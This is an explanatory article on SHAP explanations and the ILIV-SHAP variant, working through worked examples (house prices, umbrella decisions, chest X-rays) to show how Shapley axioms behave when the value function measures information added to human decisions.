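# Shapley explanations of the information a model adds to human decisions

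## What does a SHAP explanation tell someone who has already made a judgment?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It gives each input a score, and the scores add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), using arithmetic from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 theorem on how players should split what they win together. Developers use SHAP to find out what a model relies on. Companies also show the scores to the people who make the final decision, such as analysts reviewing possible fraud, who have often already formed their own opinion. A recent variant, ILIV-SHAP, uses the same arithmetic to divide up how much a prediction could improve these people's decisions, rather than how far the prediction is from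 the average.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, ran an experiment in which people guessed the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. They saw six facts about each house and wrote down a guess. Later they saw a model's prediction for the same house and could change their minds, and some of them saw SHAP scores as well. One screenshot of the interface pairs a guess of $160,000 with a prediction of $134,900 and these scores:

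| Feature | This house | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fireplaces | 0 | −$13,300 |
| Year built | 1900 | −$7,500 |
| Feature Y | 100 | −$6,200 |
| Garage capacity | 2 cars | −$1,100 |
| Living area above ground | 1,627 sq ft | +$1,000 |
| Feature X | 380 | +$4,800 |

A feature is an input to the model. X and Y are the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish; the researchers hid the names and rescaled the values to make them hard for people to use. The six scores sum to −$22,300, so the model's average prediction, to which they are added, must be about $157,200. The largest score, −$13,300, is for the lack of fireplaces. But the person already knew about the fireplaces when they guessed $160,000, so it isn't obvious how they should use that score.

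### Splitting a prediction among features

The model needs all six inputs to produce a price, so "the prediction without the fireplaces" has to be defined. SHAP defines it by holding a subset of the features at this house's values and averaging the model's output over the values that the other features might take. Each subset is called a coalition (in game theory the features would be players), and six features make 64 of them. The average is the coalition prediction. For the empty coalition it is the model's overall average, and for the full coalition it is the model's prediction for this house.

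Suppose a model predicts a house's price from only two features, living area (large or small) and garage (yes or no), and all four combinations are equally common. It predicts $100,000 for a small house without a garage, $120,000 for a small house with one, $140,000 for a large house without one and $200,000 for a large house with one. The house in question is large and has a garage. The coalition prediction is $140,000 when neither feature is known, $170,000 when only the area is known, $160,000 when only the garage is known, and $200,000 when both are known.

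If the area is added first, it raises the prediction by $30,000, from $140,000 to $170,000. If it is added after the garage, it raises the prediction by $40,000, from $160,000 to $200,000. SHAP averages the two orders, so the area's score is $35,000. The garage adds $20,000 or $30,000 depending on the order, so its score is $25,000. The two scores add up to $60,000, the difference between the average prediction and this one.

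With more features there are more orders, but the idea is the same. Write *v*(*S*) for the number attached to a coalition *S*, which in SHAP is its coalition prediction; the rule *v* is the value function. For a model with *m* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all features and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The sum runs over every coalition that leaves out *i*, including the empty one. The bracket is what *i* adds when it joins *S*. The fraction is the share of all *m*! possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. In the Ames model, for instance, a given pair of features precedes the fireplaces, with the other three following, in 2! × 3! = 12 of the 720 orders. That pair gets a weight of 1/60.

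Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, state them for prediction models. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to *v* of the full coalition minus *v* of the empty one. Symmetry requires two features that add the same amount to every coalition to get the same score. The null player axiom (called "dummy" in many papers) requires a feature that adds nothing to any coalition to get a score of zero. Linearity requires that if a model's output is the average of two other models' outputs, each feature's score is the average of its scores in those two. The axioms don't specify what *v* should be, so whether they still hold in a useful form when *v* measures something other than a prediction is a separate question.

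### What counts as an absent feature

That freedom causes trouble even within ordinary SHAP. There are two common ways to average out the absent features. Conditional averaging uses only cases that share the known values: to find the coalition prediction for "large", average the model's output over large houses. Marginal averaging keeps the known values fixed and fills in the rest from houses drawn at random, whether or not the values go together. In symbols, with *f* for the model, *X* for a random house and *x* for this one,

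$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

where the barred *S* stands for the features outside the coalition. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two agree only when the features are independent of one another, as living area and garage were in the example above.

In real houses, area and having a garage are often correlated. Suppose that half of all houses are large, and that 80% of large houses and 20% of small ones have a garage. The model uses area alone and predicts $200,000 for large houses and $100,000 for small ones. For a large house with a garage, marginal averaging credits $50,000 to the area and nothing to the garage. Under conditional averaging, knowing that the house has a garage raises the coalition prediction from $150,000 to $180,000, because a house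 with a garage has an 80% chance of being large. The garage therefore receives $15,000 and the area $35,000, even though the model does not use the garage.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives the same effect for any linear model with two standardised features. A feature with no weight in the model still receives credit equal to half the correlation times the other feature's weight times its own value, which here is 0.3 × $50,000. This is consistent with the null-player axiom, because the axiom is about *v* and the garage does change *v*. The shift is larger if one feature of a linear model completely determines another. *RelShap* (2026) gives an example in which half of the credit for the derived feature moves to the feature that determines it.

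The drawback of marginal averaging, by contrast, is that it feeds the model impossible inputs. Rozenfeld's example is a child under 16 with a driving licence. With the Ames data, the inputs would include houses remodelled before they were built. The model's output on such inputs may be close to arbitrary, because its training data contained nothing like them.

Researchers disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional averaging. Rozenfeld argues that conditional averaging presents correlation as causation and that nobody should apply it to correlated features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice depends on the question, and their two experiments make a decent case for that view. In the first, they trained a model of loan defaults and reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring feature.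 The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they ordered the features by marginal scores. This test favors marginal scores almost by design, since it measures only how the model's output changes. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the conditional scores found more of the 40. This test checks the scores against something outside the model, the genes that determined the response.

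The user may not know whether the SHAP values shown are marginal or conditional. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then assumed independent features to make the computation feasible. That assumption turns the averages into marginal ones. According to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026), the popular software package shap still estimates mainly marginal values, while the package shapr estimates conditional ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues use conditional averages in their definition. Under that definition, the −$13,300 for the fireplaces can include the effect of whatever tends to go with having none, such as a smaller or plainer house.

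### When a large score is no help

Both versions of the formula use the model, the features of this house and the distribution of features across houses. Neither uses the true sale price or the person's guess.

In decision theory, the state is the unknown fact that determines how good a decision turns out to be. Here, it is the price the house really sold for. Once the model is trained, its SHAP scores don't depend on the state, so replacing every sale price in the records with a random number would leave every score the same. A feature can therefore move a prediction a long way and carry no information about the state. For example, an accident of a small training set might make the last digit of the house number shift the prediction by $10,000. SHAP would correctly report a score of $10,000, because the prediction did move by that much, but someone who adjusted their guess accordingly would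 only add noise to it.

Suppose a person noticed that the house had no fireplaces and took $13,000 off for it before settling on a guess of $160,000. Taking off another $13,000 after seeing the SHAP score would count the missing fireplaces twice. Someone else who sees the same chart may have reached $160,000 without considering the fireplaces, and for them the score could be useful. According to Guo and colleagues, a signal can add little to a person's decisions either because it has no link to the state or because the decisions already vary with the state in the way the signal does. The second reason can apply even if the person didn't use that particular feature. Someone who marked the house down for its age may have already accounted for much of the same information.

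A theoretical result makes this sharper. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how features and outcomes go together. They prove that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction adds nothing for someone like that who already has both. If the ideal decision-maker can see everything the model uses, even the prediction adds nothing. People are not like that, of course, and explanations can help them. But when someone has all six features in front of them, as in Ames, the help has to come from information that they could see and did not use. The obvious candidates in the table are the disguised features X and Y. Their scores are +$4,800 and −$6,200, both much smaller in size than the figure for the fireplaces, whose meaning anyone can grasp. (A person might still badly underrate what the lack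 of a fireplace says about a house, so this is a guess about what was new to them. SHAP has no way to check it.)

Finally, information can be true and new without changing the decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues use the choice of whether to take an umbrella to illustrate a payoff function, the rule that scores a decision once the state is known. The payoff is −100 for getting caught in the rain without an umbrella, −50 for carrying one on a dry day, and 0 otherwise, so taking the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above one third. A feature that raises the forecast from 50% to 90% would get a large SHAP score, even though the person should take the umbrella either way. A feature that raises it from 30% to 40% moves the forecast only a quarter as far but changes the better choice from leaving the umbrella to taking it.

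This last problem doesn't arise with the house-price guesses. The participants' bonus shrank as the squared error of their guesses grew, so almost any new information about the price was a reason to change the guess. But a buyer deciding whether to pay an asking price of $120,000 is in the umbrella situation. The house looks worth buying at the average prediction of $157,200, and it still does at $134,900.

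### How people and models do together

This matters partly because people who see a model's output don't usually make good use of it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) for tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. In one experiment they discuss, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the model alone 73%, and people with the model 69%. Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference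 across the experiments.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. They report 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (−0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the effect sizes allow the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That finding is exploratory, and the analysis left out experiments with simple predictive models, the kind that usually come with SHAP scores, so it provides little evidence about charts like the one for the Ames house.

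Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that participants mostly did not learn the right answers. When people got explanations without such feedback, the human–AI combination performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With feedback the estimate was +0.30, but it rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. No study in the set had varied the feedback experimentally, so the contrast is worth testing but is weak evidence that feedback made the difference.

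The closest test of SHAP itself comes from fraud detection and similar risk decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 case reviews with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation or with none. The eight kinds included both marginal and conditional averaging. None reliably improved accuracy. Scores from conditional averaging left accuracy practically unchanged but raised the odds of a more confident answer by 58%.

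## How is the value a prediction adds to human decisions measured?

Guo and colleagues measure how much a prediction could add to human decisions by comparing the best average payoff an ideal decision-maker could get from knowing only what people decided with the best it could get from knowing the model's prediction as well. This ideal decision-maker, called the rational benchmark, knows how often each combination of decisions, predictions and outcomes occurs, and always makes the choice with the highest expected payoff. No real person can do this, so people may not achieve the full gain.

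### The value of a signal

The umbrella decision is small enough to work through by hand. As before, a person loses 100 points for getting wet and 50 for carrying the umbrella on a dry day. The state is whether it rains, and it rains on 40% of days. The probabilities in this example are illustrative.

Someone with no information has to make the same choice every day. Always taking an umbrella has a payoff of −50 on the 60% of days that are dry, for an average of −30. Never taking one has a payoff of −100 on the 40% of days that are rainy, for an average of −40. The benchmark choice is therefore always to take an umbrella, so *R*(∅) = −30, where *R* is the benchmark's average payoff and ∅ means no signal.

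A signal is anything the decision-maker observes that may carry information about the state, such as the temperature, a cloudy sky or a model's prediction. Suppose a model predicts the weather correctly on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry days. On 32% of all days it predicts rain and rain comes, and on 12% it predicts rain and the day stays dry. After a prediction of rain, then, the chance of rain is 32/44, or about 73%. This is the posterior belief, and the general rule is to divide the joint probability of signal and state by the probability of the signal:

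$$\pi(\omega \mid z) = \frac{\pi(z,\omega)}{\pi(z)}$$

Here ω is the state and *z* is the value that the signal takes. (Guo and colleagues print π(ω) in the denominator. That must be a slip, because it would give the probability of the signal in a given state, which is 80% in this example. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, give the correct formula.)

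After a prediction of dry weather, the chance of rain is 8/56, or 14%. Taking the umbrella is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above one third, so the benchmark decision-maker takes it when the model predicts rain and leaves it otherwise. They carry it unnecessarily on 12% of days, which lowers the average payoff by 6 points, and get wet on 8% of days, which lowers it by 8. The average payoff is therefore −14. With no signal it is −30, so the information value of the model's prediction is −14 − (−30) = 16.

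For any signal *V* and any payoff function *u*, the same calculation is

$$R(V) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(d^*(V),\omega)\bigr], \qquad d^*(z) = \arg\max_d\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(d,\omega)\mid V=z\bigr]$$

where *d*\*(*z*) is the best decision after seeing *z*. The information value is *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅). Nobody who has only *V* to go on can average more than *R*(*V*), whatever method they use.

The subtraction matters because a payoff can be good even when the signal contributes very little. Wu and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which people see a temperature forecast and decide whether to salt a car park. They lose 100 points if they don't salt and it freezes, and 10 if they salt and it doesn't. The expected low is always 5°C, but the spread around it varies between trials. Without looking at the forecast, they can average −7.96 points by never salting. A chart that shows only the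 expected temperature doesn't change that average, because it looks the same in every trial. Charts that also show the spread raise it to −5.69, so they are worth 2.27 points. If the researchers paid $1 a trial plus a cent per point, a perfect reader of these charts would average 94.3 cents a trial and someone who ignored them could average 92.0, so people would have almost no reason to look.

### What the human decisions already contain

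A model that adds 16 points for someone with no other information may add much less for someone who has looked out of the window. To measure the difference, Guo and colleagues treat the person's own decisions as a signal available to the benchmark.

Suppose the person takes an umbrella on 80% of rainy days and leaves it at home on 80% of dry ones. As a signal, these decisions are exactly as good as the model's predictions, so *R*(*D*) = −14, where *D* stands for the human decisions. Suppose also that the person and the model make their mistakes independently of each other, given the weather. Then there are four kinds of day:

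| Person | Model's prediction | Share of days | Chance of rain | Best decision | Average cost per day, over all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes umbrella | Rain | 28% | 91% | Take | 1.2 |
| Takes umbrella | Dry | 16% | 40% | Take | 4.8 |
| Leaves umbrella | Rain | 16% | 40% | Take | 4.8 |
| Leaves umbrella | Dry | 40% | 4% | Leave | 1.6 |

The costs add up to 12.4, so the benchmark averages −12.4 when it has both signals. The prediction improves on the human decisions by only 1.6 points. This is its agent-complementary information value, or ACIV:

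$$\mathrm{ACIV}(V;D) = R(D,V) - R(D)$$

All of the 1.6 comes from the third row. On those days the person would leave the umbrella at home, but the 40% chance of rain is above one third. Taking the umbrella gains 40 points on average (a 40% chance of avoiding −100) and loses 30 (a 60% chance of −50), for a net gain of 10 on 16% of days. In the second row the person and the model also disagree, but the person would already take the umbrella and should still take it.

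Statisticians have long calculated the same kind of difference when deciding whether to collect more data. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) calls it the partial value of sample information, which is the further reduction in loss from basing a decision on two data sources instead of the first alone. Guo and colleagues extend this by using human decisions as the first source.

The model's accuracy does not determine its ACIV. If the person and the model both went by the same clouds and always agreed, the model would still be right 80% of the time and worth 16 points alone, but its ACIV would be zero. A model that is worthless alone can also have a high ACIV. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the state depends on whether two coin flips match, so neither flip is useful without the other. If the human decisions reflected one flip, a model that reported the other would have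 the largest ACIV possible, because the two flips together reveal the state.

Real people may also misjudge the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of AI assistance into the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge and the distortion from how the person uses it. It studies correlation neglect, a distortion in which people treat the AI's recommendation as independent evidence when it rests partly on what they already knew. In the example with the shared clouds, someone who made this mistake would think the chance of rain was 4% instead of 14% when both pointed to a dry day. The error wouldn't change the decision about the umbrella, but it would change the decision about the car park, where salting is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 10%. ACIV measures the value of what the AI adds but not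 the distortion.

### Why people don't have to be rational

The benchmark gives human decisions to a perfectly rational reader, even though the people who made them were not perfectly rational. Guo and colleagues reason that if people use a piece of information, it must eventually show up as variation in their decisions. Calculating the benchmark therefore requires only the joint distribution of those decisions and the state, not how people reached the decisions or whether they were good.

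Suppose someone reads the sky as well as the person above but always does the opposite of what it suggests, leaving the umbrella on 80% of rainy days and carrying it on 80% of dry ones. Their average payoff is −56. The benchmark can reverse their choices, so *R*(*D*) is still −14 and the model's ACIV is still 1.6. Wu and colleagues introduced this way of scoring decisions as the "calibrated behavioral score" and used it to separate two kinds of failure. They call the gap between −14 and −56 optimization loss, because the person's behavior contains the information but they do not act on it properly. Belief loss is the gap between the calibrated score and what the benchmark could achieve with everything the person saw. It arises when people fail to respond differently to situations that differ.

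A real person can therefore gain more from a model than its ACIV. The contrary umbrella-carrier could gain 42 points by following the model blindly, even though the ACIV is 1.6. The benchmark limits the final result, so nobody working only from these human decisions and these predictions can average more than −12.4.

A large ACIV doesn't mean that the person has anything to contribute, either. If the model were perfect and the person decided by tossing a coin, the model's ACIV would be 30, but it would be best to ignore the person. The earlier framework in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is better suited to detecting this, because it measures the benchmark's gain over the better of the human and the AI alone, which is zero in this case. But its benchmark can only choose between the two recommendations. For the house where a participant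 guessed $160,000 and the model predicted $134,900, it would have to pick one of those figures, while the benchmark behind ACIV could choose $145,000 if that were the best estimate based on the records.

Inferring what people know from their decisions is harder when they have few options. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home may have thought the chance of rain was 5% or 30%, and the decision doesn't show which. Wu and colleagues warn about this for yes-or-no choices, and recommend offering more options or asking people for their beliefs directly. If the payoff rewards accurate probabilities, a model that forecasts 5% on some of the days the person leaves the umbrella at home and 30% on others will appear to add information even if the person already had it.

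### The value of one prediction

ACIV is an average over all the predictions a model makes. An explanation of a single prediction needs a figure for that prediction, and Guo and colleagues call it the instance-level agent-complementary information value, or ILIV. It has two arguments: the prediction that the model made, *z*, and the prediction that the benchmark receives, *z*′. These are usually the same, but the definition allows them to differ:

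$$\mathrm{ILIV}^{z}(z';D) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(d^*(z',D),\omega) - u(d^*(D),\omega)\,\bigm|\,V=z\bigr]$$

The average runs over only the cases in which the model predicted *z*. Within them, the formula compares what the benchmark earns if it believes the prediction was *z*′ with what it earns from the human decisions alone. In the umbrella example there are four possibilities:

| Model's prediction | Benchmark receives "rain" | Benchmark receives "dry" |
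|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3.64 | 0 |
| Dry | −31.4 | 0 |

When the model predicts rain, the person has left the umbrella at home in 16/44 of cases. The prediction is worth 10 points in those cases and nothing in the others, so it is worth 3.64 points on average. A prediction of dry weather is correct 86% of the time, but its ILIV is zero because it never changes the best decision. Someone carrying the umbrella should still keep it, and someone who left it at home was right to do so.

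The value of a prediction depends heavily on the payoffs. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day lost 80 points instead of 50, taking one would be worthwhile only when the chance of rain was above 44%. The best decision would then be to leave the umbrella at home whenever the person and the model disagreed. A prediction of rain would add nothing, and a prediction of dry weather would add about 2.3 points.

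The −31.4 is the value of false information. On days when the model predicts dry weather, the benchmark averages −11.4 using the human decisions alone. If it is told that the model predicted rain instead of its actual prediction, it takes the umbrella every time and averages −42.9, because 86% of those days are dry. Guo and colleagues allow such mismatches because ILIV-SHAP has to assign a value to the coalition prediction even when only some of the features are known, and that prediction then usually differs from the model's actual one.

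When the benchmark receives the actual prediction, ILIV can't be negative. For each combination of prediction and human decision, the benchmark makes the choice with the highest average payoff. The choice it would have made without the prediction is still one of its options, so having the prediction can't lower its average payoff. Following the prediction can still lose 50 points on a single day, because no rain comes on 60% of the days when the person leaves the umbrella and the model predicts rain. ILIV averages over the possible outcomes given the prediction, so it doesn't depend on how any one day turned out.

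Weighting each prediction's ILIV by how often that prediction occurs gives the ACIV:

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\mathrm{ILIV}^{z}(z;D) = R(D,V) - R(D) = \mathrm{ACIV}(V;D)$$

In the example, 0.44 × 3.64 + 0.56 × 0 = 1.6.

Both facts are instances of a general result in economics. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) defines the value of a piece of news as the expected payoff of the decision it leads to, minus the expected payoff of the decision one would have made without it, both calculated using the updated belief. For a choice between two options, news has value only if it moves the belief across the threshold, and that value is proportional to how far past the threshold the belief ends up. With the umbrella payoffs, news that raises the chance of rain from below one third to *p* is worth 150 × (*p* − 1/3) points. At *p* = 40%, this is the 10 points found above.

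Frankel and Kamenica show that when estimates are scored by squared error, as the house prices are, the value of news is the square of the change in the best estimate. Suppose the benchmark's estimate for a house is $155,000 given a participant's guess, and $145,000 given both the guess and the model's prediction. The prediction is then worth four times as much as one that changes the estimate by $5,000, and its value would be the same if it raised the estimate by $10,000 instead of lowering it. ILIV averages this squared change over all the guesses people make for houses with that prediction.

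Frankel and Kamenica also prove that there is no decision problem in which the value of news equals the plain distance between the old belief and the new one. SHAP scores add up to the plain difference between a model's prediction and its average prediction. So the size of that difference can't be used as the value of the information, even when the model predicts a probability and people take its predictions at face value.

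### Chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues tried the measure on hospital records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The state was whether a patient had cardiac dysfunction, which they determined from two blood tests, NT-proBNP and troponin, with cutoffs that depended on age. The human decisions came from radiologists' reports on the patients' chest X-rays. A rule-based program labeled each report positive, negative or uncertain.

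The researchers then fine-tuned five image-recognition models (VisionTransformer, SwinTransformer, ResNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet) to predict cardiac dysfunction from the X-rays. They trained the models on 12,228 images and tested them on another 12,229. Given one patient with the condition and one without, the models gave the higher score to the patient who had it between 76% and 80% of the time. The payoff was the Brier score, which here is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

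Guo and colleagues scaled the results by the total available value, which is the benchmark's payoff with the report labels and all five predictions minus its payoff with no information. Adding any one of the five models' predictions to the report labels raised the payoff by at least 20% of that total. (The corresponding figure for the umbrella model is 9%, or 1.6 out of 17.6.) VisionTransformer added slightly more than the others, and Inception-v3 slightly less. The radiologists' labels also added information to every model. Guo and colleagues suggest looking into what the radiologists could see or knew that the models' training data did not include.

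The 20% is a share of what these six signals contain together. The X-rays were too complex to include as a signal, so the five predictions stood in for them. Some of the value that the models added may have come from the labelling, because a written report contains far more than a three-way label. A radiologist who wrote "uncertain", for example, may have had a good idea of how likely the problem was. Some may also have come from the models having an easier task, since they were trained specifically to predict the blood test results, while the reports described X-rays. The figure therefore doesn't show that the radiologists overlooked that much. The finding that radiologists add something to the models is safer in this respect, because the full reports contain everything in the labels and could only have added more.

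## Which Shapley axioms carry over, and in what form?

ILIV-SHAP gives each coalition the ILIV of its coalition prediction. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's prediction in the case at hand, and *g*ₛ(*x*) for the coalition prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The value function is then

$$v(S) = \mathrm{ILIV}^{f(x)}\bigl(g_S(x);D\bigr)$$

This is the average gain over the human decisions *D*, across the cases where the model predicts *f*(*x*), if the benchmark acts as though the prediction were *g*ₛ(*x*).

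Shapley's four axioms hold for this *v* because they hold for any *v*. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), who are among SHAP's harshest critics, make this point in *The Explanation Game*. But the axioms don't guarantee the facts about a model that people usually read into them. With ILIV-SHAP, the scores can satisfy efficiency without adding up to the quantity people care about, and a useless feature can get a nonzero score without violating the null-player axiom.

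A small example is enough for most of the tests. It has two independent features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The state and the model's prediction both equal *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the payoff is minus the squared error. The person knows only *x*₁ and gives it as their estimate. Because the model is always right, a benchmark decision made with access to the prediction equals the prediction, whatever the person's estimate.

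Take the case *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 1, where the model predicts 2. Across all the cases with that prediction, *x*₁ has an average of 1 and a variance of ½, so the person's estimates have a mean squared error of 1.5. The prediction removes this error completely, which makes it worth 1.5 points. Other coalitions do worse:

| Features known | Coalition prediction | Squared error after adopting it | *v*(*S*) |
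|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | −2.5 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *x*₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each feature adds 3 points if it joins first and 1 point if it joins second, so each scores 2.

### Efficiency

The two scores add up to 4, although the prediction is worth only 1.5. This doesn't violate the axiom, because *v* is −2.5 before any feature is added. If you add the features one at a time, in any order, the changes in *v* add up to its last value minus its first, which is 1.5 − (−2.5) = 4. The scores are averages of these changes over all orders, so they also add up to 4.

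The problem arises with the empty coalition, where no features are known. Its prediction is the model's average, 0, and the benchmark treats that number as if the model had predicted it. The benchmark therefore discards the person's estimate and ends up with an error of 4. With no prediction, it would have used the person's estimate, which has an error of 1.5. So 2.5 of the 4 points of credit are for removing the error added by treating the average as a prediction.

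In the May 2025 version of their paper, Guo and colleagues write this term out:

$$\mathrm{ILIV}^{f(x)}\bigl(f(x);D\bigr) = \mathrm{ILIV}^{f(x)}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)];D\bigr) + \sum_i \phi_i$$

The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 omits it from the sentence about efficiency. Anyone who relied on that sentence would conclude that the prediction in the example was worth 4 points.

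Game theorists often assume that the empty coalition has a value of zero. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains that this is usually harmless because subtracting *v*(∅) from every coalition's value doesn't change the marginal contributions. For the same reason, the subtraction doesn't help here. The full coalition's value would become 4, and each feature would still score 2.

Setting *v*(∅) to zero and leaving the other coalitions' values unchanged helps. The benchmark then uses the person's estimate until it has at least one feature. Each feature adds 0.5 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so each scores 0.75 and the sum is 1.5, as it should be.

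But this repair also adds the old *v*(∅), divided by the number of features *m*, to every score, because each feature joins first in 1/*m* of the orders. In the example, this lowers both scores by 1.25. The differences between the scores stay the same, but the scores' ratios and signs can change.

Suppose the model also receives a random number, *x*₃, and ignores it. Before the repair, *x*₃ scores zero. After the repair, adding *x*₃ first lowers the value from 0 to −2.5, because the benchmark now receives the average prediction. Its score becomes −0.83, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ score 1.17 each instead of 0.75. *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) notes that removing a null player leaves everyone else's Shapley value unchanged. But *x*₃ is no longer a null player, so an input with no effect on the model now changes the other inputs' scores.

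The alternative is to keep the original scores and show the intercept, just as SHAP charts often show the average prediction. A chart that starts at −2.5, adds 2 twice and ends at 1.5 is correct, but a radiologist would need some explanation to understand it.

### Symmetry and null player

Features *i* and *j* must receive the same score if *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) for every coalition *S* that contains neither. To prove this, we pair each order of the features with the order that swaps *i* and *j*. Feature *i* adds the same amount in the first order as *j* adds in the second.

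In SHAP, this condition means that the two features lead to the same coalition predictions. Equal predictions are also sufficient in ILIV-SHAP, since *v* depends on the coalition only through its prediction, but they aren't necessary. When *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, the model predicts 0. Knowing only *x*₁ gives a coalition prediction of 1, and knowing only *x*₂ gives −1. Both predictions are wrong by 1, so the two coalitions have the same value and the features tie in ILIV-SHAP, while SHAP gives them 1 and −1. The condition places no requirement on what the person knew, and in both cases *x*₁ and *x*₂ tie even though the person knew only one of them.

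If adding a feature never changes the coalition prediction, it never changes *v* either, so the feature is a null player and scores zero. A feature that the model ignores may not be a null player, because it can still receive credit through conditional averaging.

ILIV-SHAP can make this effect larger. In the earlier example of a model that used only living area, SHAP gave the garage 30% of the credit. If the model's prices are exactly right, payoffs depend on squared error, and the benchmark uses every coalition prediction without adjustment, ILIV-SHAP gives the garage 42%. When the garage joins first, it reduces the error from $50,000 to $20,000, which is a 60% reduction in error but an 84% reduction in squared error. The garage joins first half the time, so its share of the credit is half of each percentage.

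A feature can change the coalition prediction and still be a null player. For example, the earlier feature that raises the forecast of rain from 50% to 90% is a null player if it doesn't change the best choice in any other coalition either.

Even a feature with no connection to the state can score well. Suppose a house's price depends only on *x*₁, but the model has overfitted and predicts *x*₁ + *n*, where *n* comes from the house number. Both *x*₁ and *n* again have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The person makes the same guess for every house, so their decisions carry no information. Because half of the variation in the predictions is noise, the benchmark's best estimate of the price is half of the model's prediction.

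For a house with *x*₁ = 1 and *n* = 1, the model predicts 2 and the benchmark estimates 1. Receiving the actual prediction is worth 1 point. Either feature alone gives a coalition prediction of 1, which is worth 0.75 points, and receiving the average is worth nothing. Each feature adds 0.75 if it joins first and 0.25 if it joins second, so the house number scores 0.5, the same as the only feature that affects the price.

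This happens because *v* gives a coalition credit for reproducing the model's prediction. Knowing *n* brings the coalition's prediction closer to the model's, even though it doesn't help anyone estimate the price. If the entire prediction were noise, the benchmark wouldn't use it and every feature would score zero. So ILIV-SHAP can detect when a whole prediction is uninformative, but not when a single feature within an informative prediction is.

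### Linearity

The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of coalition values, so if one value function is the average of two others, its scores are the averages of their scores. This is useful in SHAP because averaging two models also averages their coalition predictions. A developer who combines 100 models by averaging their outputs can get the combined model's SHAP scores by averaging the 100 sets of scores.

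ILIV-SHAP doesn't allow this, because the information in a prediction doesn't depend on the prediction's scale. Suppose the model in the first example reported 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂) instead. For the house with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, the SHAP scores would double from 1 to 2. The benchmark accounts for how predictions and states go together, so it would treat a 4 as it previously treated a 2, and the ILIV-SHAP scores would still be 2 and 2.

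Averaging two models does not average their feature scores either. A model that predicts −(*x*₁ + *x*₂) is just as informative as the original, since the benchmark can reverse the sign, so both features again score 2. But the average of the two models predicts 0 for every house and contains no information, so both features score 0 instead of 2.

Linearity is more useful for combining payoff functions. If two payoff functions have the same best decision for every belief the benchmark might hold, that decision is also best under their average. Each coalition's value under the average is then the average of its values under the two functions, and the same holds for the scores. Proper scoring rules meet this condition because reporting one's true belief is always best under them. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, so the ILIV-SHAP scores under an equal mixture of them are the averages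 of the scores under each.

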